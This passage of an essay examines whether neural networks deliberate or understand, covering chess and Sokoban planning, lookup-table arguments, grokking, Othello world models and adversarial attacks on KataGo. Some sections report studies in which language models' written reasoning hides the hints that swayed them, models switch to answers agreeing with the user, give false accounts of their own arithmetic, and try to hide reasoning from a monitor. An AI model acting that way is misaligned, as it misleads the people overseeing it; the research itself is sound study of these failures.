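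To test this explanation, they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of those puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, though it failed some it had solved before. The final move therefore seems to depend on both look-ahead and a learned preference for safety, which can outweigh look-ahead.

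The same network also estimates each player's chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles where it discarded the solution, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Comparing these two estimates before moving would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, but a single pass through the network's layers didn't make the comparison.

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, and Miłosz and colleagues found that puzzle results can be a poor guide to overall playing strength. They trained a Leela network further by having it play itself without search, which raised its score on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength about the same or slightly higher. A version they trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points. At that difference, its expected score against the original would be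 about 18%.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, provides stronger evidence of deliberation. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions.

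The agent's internal activity at each square showed whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually traced routes between the boxes and the targets. The routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

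To find out whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its internal activity to remove the short route from the plan and direct the plan towards the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the agent walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Random changes of a similar size had this effect in 27.8% of cases. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Pfungst had confirmed his explanation of Clever Hans in a similar way, by giving the horse the signal himself.

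The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came mostly from examples in which a better route replaced a blocked one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for this kind of replacement in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's connections encode how each push moves a box, and they extend a plan one square at a time. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along the plan and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

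So the network contains part of a model of the game, uses it to extend possible routes and drops those that fail. This fits the definition of deliberation well, although the network's designers never programmed it to plan. A network trained with a "model-free" method can therefore still use a model to choose its actions.

### Deliberation without understanding

An agent can deliberate perfectly and still lack much of what we mean by understanding. Suppose a chess program searches every line five moves deep, counting both players' moves, with about 30 legal moves at each turn. It examines about 30<sup>5</sup>, or 24.3 million, lines and is certain to find any checkmate that White can force in three of its own moves. It can also adapt well to a rule change by searching again under the new rule. But it has no basis for explaining that a particular checkmate works because a bishop guards the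 king's only escape. To find that out, someone would have to remove the bishop, run the search again and notice what had changed.

SAT solvers are a clearer example of search without understanding. These programs take a list of conditions and look for yes-or-no choices that meet them all. A simple solver makes a choice, works out what follows, and goes back to try something else when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it must put eleven guests in ten single rooms. Anyone who can count can see that this is impossible. The solver gives the first ten guests a room each, finds no room for the eleventh, and tries another arrangement. There are 3,628,800 ways (10 × 9 × … × 1) to arrange the first ten guests, and every one fails. With twenty-one guests and twenty rooms, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to arrange the first twenty.

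Better solvers use their dead ends to avoid much of this repetition. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for this problem, the standard kind of reasoning behind them still takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Programmers can avoid this by giving the solver a way to count. It then needs only the fact that there are more guests than rooms, and doesn't have to keep working out who could go in which room.

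Dennett similarly writes that real Popperian creatures do not understand what they are doing, though it is tempting to imagine them wisely building and testing a model on purpose. He calls his four creatures caricatures. On this view, an animal can be competent at deliberating without comprehending that it deliberates or why it helps.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) tested whether we can learn how people deliberate by asking them. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

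People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One man mentioned the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The earrings can't have caused his choice, so he must have come up with the reason afterwards. People's explanations were also about as detailed and confident after a swap as without one. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that any deliberation took place. This doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. Many of these choices were between two strangers' faces that people may have liked about equally, and someone who has spent an hour comparing mortgages is in a better position to say why she chose one.

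Language models raise the same problem, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of deliberation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether it is one in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

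Written reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and the same question with the rivers swapped. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with plausible arguments that contradicted each other. The worst model did this for 13% of pairs and the best for 0.04%. Models can also give a false account of how they added two numbers.

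The discarded chess solutions suggest one way this might happen. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and others in which the middle layers of language models contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it with one that agreed with the user. If such a model then wrote an argument for its answer, the argument, like the earrings, would have little to do with the choice.

However, written reasoning can help a model reach its answer even when it leaves something out. Scott Emmons and his colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have reached anyway from reasoning the model needs to reach its answer. Most models can answer an easy multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so the text may play little part. On a problem with too many steps for that, the model has to write down intermediate results, much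 as someone adding up forty lane lengths needs to write down subtotals. Emmons and colleagues found that when a task required written reasoning, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they received substantial help.

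## Understanding, and the look-up table that lacks it

Tom and Mina both get full marks in a test on the multiplication table up to 10 × 10. Tom has memorised the hundred answers like a list of phone numbers. Mina knows that 7 × 8 means seven eights, so if she forgets the answer she can work it out by adding five eights and two eights (40 + 16 = 56). Most people would say that Mina understands multiplication and Tom doesn't, although they gave the same answers. Step 4 of von Osten's reasoning, which goes from an inner representation to understanding, depends on what Mina has that Tom lacks.

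### Accounts of understanding

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses earlier accounts of understanding by Stephen Grimm, Jonathan Kvanvig, Alison Hills, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, and adds a new one. The table applies each account to the two pupils.

| Account | What understanding requires | Tom | Mina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm, Kvanvig | Grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another | Has a hundred separate facts | Sees that 7 × 8 must be eight more than 6 × 8 |
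| Hills | Being able to explain something, and to do the same in similar cases | Can say only that the answer is 56 | Can explain the 56, and gets 13 × 8 from 80 + 24 |
| de Regt | Skill with a theory whose consequences one can see without exact calculation | Has no theory to use | Sees that 19 × 21 is a little under 400 |
| Wilkenfeld | Getting useful information from a shorter description | Stores every answer | Stores a few facts and a method |
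| Queloz and Beckmann | A mental model of how the subject hangs together, which allows prediction and compression | Can't predict an answer he hasn't learned | Can predict answers she has never seen |

All these accounts favour Mina, but they disagree about a third pupil, Ravi, who has learned long multiplication by rote. He can multiply numbers of any length, but he doesn't know why he writes the second row one place to the left. He fails Grimm and Kvanvig's requirement, because he doesn't see how the rows contribute to the answer. He meets half of Hills's, since he can handle new cases but can't explain them. Yet his method is short and works for every pair of numbers, so as compression it is at least as good as Mina's. Wilkenfeld could reply that Ravi gets less useful information from his method, since it doesn't tell him in advance that 19 × 21 will be a little under 400. But then the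 pupils differ in what they can do with their compressed knowledge rather than in how compressed it is.

Hills's requirement has its own difficulties. Tom could also memorise an explanation, such as that five eights and two eights make 56. Asking him to explain 7 × 9 would expose him, so the test depends largely on similar cases. Requiring an explanation also seems to exclude people who have a good grasp of something but struggle to put it into words. Queloz and Beckmann allow for such people, since on their account a chess grandmaster's feel for a position can rest on a mental model that she can't state. They also describe an "opaque understanding", found in large climate models and neural networks, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

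Queloz and Beckmann think we ask for explanations because we need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. We can't watch a doctor treat every possible patient, and two doctors with the same record may do very differently with an unfamiliar disease. Asking for an explanation, or posing an awkward "what if" question, is a quick way to find out which doctor would do better.

### What compression captures

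The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". The idea has a simple measure. If *D* is a set of data and *M* is a model of it, the total description has length

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever we still have to write down once we have the model. The model compresses the data if this total is less than the length of the data alone. For example, the products of all pairs of numbers with up to three digits fill a list of about six million digits. Ravi's method fits on a page and leaves nothing over, because it gives every answer exactly. If it got one answer in a hundred wrong, we would have to add a list of 10,000 corrections.

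Queloz and Beckmann think Chaitin's slogan goes too far. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month. A program that makes a .zip file is like the stenographer. It looks for repeated strings and common symbols, and uses no information about what the text describes.

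They conclude that compression always relies on some structure, which may belong to the subject or only to the notation. So although understanding produces compression, a short description is evidence of understanding only if we know which kind of structure it relies on.

### A machine with every answer

Tom's list fails as soon as someone asks him for 13 × 8. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine whose list never fails. It takes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block's argument goes as follows:

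1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team could therefore write down a sensible reply to everything the judge might type at every point, and a simple machine could look the replies up.
3. This machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed.
4. The machine has no intelligence of its own.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

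The team might keep the replies consistent by writing what one programmer's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a remark, and the machine finds it in the table and prints Aunt Bertha's reply. After each later remark, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the next reply. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

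The first premise is hard to fault. A longer test would only need a longer table, and Block points out that no human could pass a 500-year test. He grants that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died, while the table would still run out. But an objection based on this difference relies on facts about people's inner workings, which the view he was attacking was supposed to do without.

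The third premise also survives the objection that Aunt Bertha wouldn't know this morning's news. Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know it either, and we wouldn't conclude that he can't think.

### The size of the table

The second premise requires far more than a large team. Programmers sometimes store a table of answers so they don't have to calculate them each time. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where "GLUT" is short for "giant look-up table", Yudkowsky gives the example of multiplying two numbers from 1 to 100, which takes 10,000 entries. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of entries by a hundred. The figures in the table below assume that a cubic centimetre can store a trillion bits.

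| Longest numbers | Entries | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 10<sup>6</sup> | A grain of sand |
| 10 digits | 10<sup>20</sup> | About three Olympic swimming pools |
| 20 digits | 10<sup>40</sup> | Nearly the volume of Jupiter |

Ravi can multiply two 20-digit numbers with 400 one-digit products and a lot of adding. A look-up table the size of the Earth would hold only about one in a thousand of the answers. If someone picks pairs of such numbers at random, the table has about one chance in a billion of containing three answers in a row. A system that gets a few right is enough to show that it isn't looking them up, as long as nobody is giving it the answers, as von Osten gave them to Hans.

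A look-up table for conversations would need far more entries. Block reports an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each of the judge's 50 remarks reduces this to about 10<sup>750</sup>, which is still far too many to store.

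McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a larger figure, because a judge can also type nonsense or a whole paragraph. He allows up to 85 words per turn, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, and gets about 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks. Fifty turns make 10<sup>18,350</sup> possible sequences. (McDermott writes 10<sup>17,500</sup>, a difference that hardly matters here.) The observable universe has room for only about 10<sup>185</sup> cubes one Planck length across, a scale far smaller than any particle, so even the replies to the judge's first remark wouldn't fit if each took up one cube.

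Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a memorising machine could keep talking. He assumed that the universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits, a generous limit. A character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, because the letters before it make it fairly predictable, so there are about 2<sup>*n*</sup> ordinary conversations of *n* characters. That number reaches 10<sup>200</sup> when *n* is about 660, and 660 characters take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the machine would run out of replies in under five minutes.

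The machine also has to fetch each reply, and no signal can travel faster than light, so a bigger store holds more conversations but takes longer to answer. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) uses this limit to lower the maximum conversation length to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could sustain a conversation for 5.6 seconds.

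### Possible machines and real ones

Block had expected the objection that his machine would be too big to build, and replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. In the same way, the possibility of an unintelligent machine that could hold any conversation refutes the view that intelligence is simply the capacity for sensible conversation.

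He added that the machine might be physically possible, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and a head-sized object can hold unlimited information. Shieber answered that current physics rules this out, because a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

Shieber accepts the logical point, and defends the test as a source of evidence. Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. We try *k* of them at random and pass the machine if it copes with more than three quarters. The probability of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then less than

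e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

This is about 1 in 500 after 100 trials and less than 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> after 1,000. A machine that really can deal with half of all possible conversations can't have stored them all, so it must produce its replies some other way.

The calculation depends on the judge choosing questions freely. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared. The resulting transcript may look impressive, but only the person who chose the questions can know whether they were a fair sample.

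We could redefine intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation without an enormous store of responses. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what goes on inside the machine. He is right about the definition, but von Osten's inference was about a real horse, and Shieber's argument matters more for real systems. A system that succeeds over a large enough range of freely chosen questions has not memorised the answers. Shieber claims only that Block's machine gives us no reason to doubt that such a system is intelligent, not that he has shown it must be.

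### Where the answers came from

Block thinks his machine obviously lacks intelligence, and says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The man plays brilliantly, but the games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

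Yudkowsky makes a related point in an essay about consciousness: a table that gives the right replies is extremely improbable, so we should ask where it came from. If we filled in the million products of three-digit numbers with random six-digit strings, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 10<sup>6,000,000</sup>. Something must have done the multiplying, just as someone worked out the times in a printed tide table. We therefore have to ask the same questions about the table's source that we asked about the table, since something that doesn't understand multiplication, such as a pocket calculator, could have filled it in.

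Block's main reason for calling the machine unintelligent is that all it does is look things up, not that its intelligence is borrowed. He says it would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident.

McDermott disputes this. He agrees that a table written by people would be a recording of their thoughts, but argues that it should therefore be disqualified from the test. An actor who answers the judge live is clearly cheating. A crowd of actors who prepare replies to every possible next remark, or every possible next two, is cheating too, and preparing further ahead never makes it fair.

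McDermott thinks a look-up table could also be built automatically. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled a person's mind. Another program could work out the model's reply to every possible conversation and store the results, as programmers store the products of numbers to save time. If we thought the original program had beliefs, he says, we should say the same of this "optimized" version. He adds that any program that runs for an hour can go through only a limited number of states. We could draw its possible histories as a branching tree, just like Block's table, so having that shape doesn't make a machine stupid.

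An example from multiplication suggests that this kind of rewriting can remove something important. Suppose we use Mina's method to work out every product up to 20 × 20, store the answers and throw the method away. If someone then changes the stored answer for 7 × 8 to 54, the table gets only that product wrong. If Mina came to believe that 7 × 8 was 54, she would also get 134 for 17 × 8, by adding 80 and 54, and 61 for 7 × 9, by adding another seven. Her mistakes would form a pattern, because she works some answers out from others. Queloz and Beckmann count patterned errors among the signs of understanding.

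We could draw Mina's possible calculations as a tree, but many of its branches would use the same method, whereas each entry in the table is independent of the others. McDermott may still be right that a table could have beliefs. But if understanding requires a grasp of how things depend on one another, a table of independent entries lacks understanding.

### The Chinese room

Block's argument is about one kind of machine, but John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is about all computer programs. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the symbols, follows the rules and passes back other symbols. Native speakers take these for good answers, though he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does,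 so running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Supporters of the systems reply are unconvinced, because they think the man could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself.

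Searle asked whether the symbols mean anything to the system, a question closely tied to consciousness. That is separate from whether the system grasps how the parts of a problem depend on one another. The rule book might be Block's table, or it might describe a method for working out products from one another and explaining the results. Whether the room understands multiplication in the way Mina does depends on which it is, but Searle's argument applies either way. Block thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent.

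### Short rules

Many things besides understanding can take the place of a huge table. Block suggested combining a small table with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If someone types a sentence containing the word "father", ELIZA may reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" This one short rule lets the program respond to an unlimited number of sentences without understanding what a father is.

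In another of McDermott's examples, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for his name. A table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, whereas a program can store whatever word follows "My name is" and repeat it later. McDermott doubts that such tricks could get a program through an unrestricted test, because they would barely shrink the table such a test would need. Beyond a certain point, he thinks, shrinking the table would require solving the real problems of how language and knowledge work.

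Suppose a narrower test consists of claimed products of two 20-digit numbers, and the task is to say whether each claim is right. There are far too many questions to store, but someone can do extremely well with a short rule made up of two quick checks, without ever multiplying the numbers.

We can check the claim that 47 × 86 is 4,042 in two ways. The last digits, 7 and 6, multiply to 42, so the answer must end in 2, which it does. The other check is to add up the digits of each number until only one digit is left, which turns 47 into 2 and 86 into 5. Multiplying these gives 10, which becomes 1, and 4,042 also becomes 1. This second check works because the single digit left shows the remainder when we divide by nine, and remainders multiply in the same way as the numbers themselves.

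Correct products always pass both checks, while a wrong answer picked at random passes about one time in 90. The checks are therefore a heuristic, a short rule that gives good answers in a limited range of cases. Researchers have found heuristics inside trained networks too. The checks compress an astronomical number of questions into a few lines, and they rely on the structure of multiplication rather than on the notation of one particular list. Someone could still use them without knowing why they work, what the right product is or even roughly how large it should be.

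It also misses some errors. Swapping two digits of an answer doesn't change their sum, so 4,402 passes both checks as well. If the examiner made every wrong answer by swapping two digits before the last, the checks would accept them all. An examiner who used only random wrong answers would see a score of about 99% and might never discover this flaw.

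## How trained networks reach right answers

An examiner who sees only a network's score can't tell whether it multiplies, runs quick checks or looks the answers up. Often nobody else can either, because programmers choose how to train a network, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's method from its weights and internal activity. They have found that networks with equally good scores can use very different methods.

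### Adding on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained repeatedly on about 30% of them.

The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the sums it had not been trained on, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got nearly all the others right too. Its score on the training sums was 100% both before and after this change, although by the end it was working them out by a general method.

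This delayed improvement is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Nanda and colleagues tracked it by switching off parts of the network at various stages of training. The general method formed gradually while the score on new sums was still low, and the score jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. The training penalised large weights, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers.

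The method puts the numbers on a circle, where adding means turning, as it does on a clock. Each number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network has the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A similar formula gives the sine. A total above 113 simply goes past the starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. It then gives every possible answer *c* the score

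cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The right answer always scores 1, but on any single circle two wrong answers score 0.998. When *k* is 14, for instance, 5 and 21 score almost as high as the right answer, 13. The network distinguishes them by adding up the scores from several circles, because different wrong answers score highly on each circle. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. The table shows some scores for 55 + 71, weighting the five circles equally.

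| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 29, which gets only about half the right answer's total.

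Other small networks add in a slightly different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the clock and describes a second one, the pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that gives 8. But the point halfway between 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's score as the clock's score multiplied by

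|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/113)|

This factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Two networks can therefore both get every sum right but differ in which sums they get right by only a narrow margin.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the two methods are the same at a more abstract level. In both, each group of neurons (the network's basic units) narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in every set. So whether the two networks use one method or two depends on how much detail our description includes. We need the more detailed description to predict which sums have narrow margins.

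### Addition in language models

A language model learns addition along with everything else. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, with between 6 and 70 billion weights, did short sums. They found many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and found no single procedure for addition.

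In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum at about 92 and another that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but combining them can give the exact answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

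The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the model had just done. The model could learn this explanation from people's writing, but that writing doesn't describe how a network can add internally, so training had to produce a separate method.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes models that explained a procedure correctly but failed to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, both gave the right procedure, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the same two numbers as an example and found that 9.9 is larger. Zhang presents this as the reverse of Dennett's "competence without comprehension". Zhang suggests that models learn to describe a procedure and to carry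 it out as separate patterns, because training to predict the next word does nothing to connect them, and expects the problem to persist in larger models of the same kind.

"Comprehension" here means only that an observer would judge from the model's explanation that it understood. Since a model can memorise an explanation, as a pupil can, its mistake doesn't show that it understood but failed to apply that understanding.

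Current models still make such mistakes, but the best ones rarely do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text. The smallest and fastest models accounted for 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly on every try in 98.3% of the question families on mathematics and other rule-following.

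Much of this success depends on reasoning before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon got every try right in 97.5% of these families when it reasoned at length, but in only 55.1% when it reasoned little. Zhang regards written steps as a workaround rather than a solution. That seems a fair description of what happens inside the network, but people also need paper for long sums, and we don't usually conclude that they can't add.

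### A board, a city and a solar system

In other tasks, the right answer depends on the state of something that isn't in the network's input. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

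The network nearly always predicted legal moves. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues excluded from its training all games that began in a certain way, about a quarter of possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games. They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the first network's activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

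A sceptic could object that the probe itself might have computed the board from information scattered through the network. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with jet streams in a climate model, which an expert could find in the output although no part of the program represents them. Nanda and colleagues weakened the objection by finding that a much simpler probe also worked if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

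The best reply comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues changed the network's activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of about 2.7 moves before the change and about 0.1 after it. The change worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore uses its record of the board to choose moves, which is what Shea's account of representation requires.

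*Mechanistic Indicators* also reports later work on this kind of network. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in larger and newer language models trained on Othello. But another group found that the original network updates its representation of the board with many local rules. One rule, for example, changes particular squares only if someone plays A4 and its neighbours are in a certain state. The network also seems to rely less on this representation near the end of a game. So a network can represent the board accurately and still rely on many local rules to update it.

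A study of taxi routes shows how gaps in the patchwork can cause errors. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. The networks almost always chose possible turns, and a probe could usually read the taxi's position from their activity. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these choices were consistent with any single map. On such a map, two routes that end at the same junction should have the same possible onward routes, and two that end at different junctions should have some that differ.

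The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from a network's routes, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed poorly on detours. Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

A network can give good directions without a consistent map if it has learned the right turns for each common approach to a junction but hasn't linked those approaches to a single place. Most trips don't reveal this, but a detour can, by bringing a taxi to the junction from an unusual direction. Networks trained on random wandering, which includes more of these unusual approaches, did better than those trained on sensible routes. In the same tests, an Othello network trained on random games also did better than one trained on games between experts. These results are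 consistent with the theorem that agents with many goals contain world models, because the networks failed at many of the trips they would have to manage for the theorem to apply.

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues tried something similar with physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies with masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r* is proportional to

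*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²

The formulas that came out looked nothing like this. Some contained sines within sines, and each sample of solar systems gave a different formula.

It isn't hard to predict an orbit without the law of gravity. If a planet goes round a circle at a steady speed, turning through an angle *θ* at each step, its next position is always

2 cos *θ* × (current position) − (previous position)

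A planet that turns 30° per step might move from (1, 0) to (0.866, 0.5). The rule then puts it at (0.5, 0.866), which is exactly right. But the rule contains neither masses nor forces, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the star became twice as heavy. Kepler's laws similarly predicted where the planets would be but didn't describe the forces acting on them.

The orbit study shows that the network didn't use Newton's law when it had to learn a closely related task, which is where a physicist would find the law most useful. The study doesn't rule out some trace of the law somewhere in the network. Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models examples of forces in simulated systems. These models could certainly have recited Newton's law, but they didn't apply it to the examples.

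### The ring that Go programs missed

The taxi networks failed when researchers blocked streets, but superhuman Go programs lost games played under the normal rules. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a very strong program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a trained network with a search through possible lines of play.

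Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit mistakes made by the Go program KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. They then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

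The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. An expert Go player on Wang's team learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The table shows how often the attackers won.

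| Program under attack | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo, searching 10 million positions per move | 72% |
| KataGo after practice on positions with rings | 92% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 78% |

After KataGo practised on ring positions, the original attacker no longer won any games. But when the attacker trained further against the improved KataGo, its success rate rose back to 92%. It still won by capturing a ring, with only slight changes to its strategy. People see only minor differences among these attacks and find them about equally easy to defend against.

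KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate a group's safety using local rules that fail for a large loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. They think self-play training is the likelier cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would correct a mistake. Nobody appears to have published a test of this weakness in newer Go programs, so it isn't clear whether they still have it.

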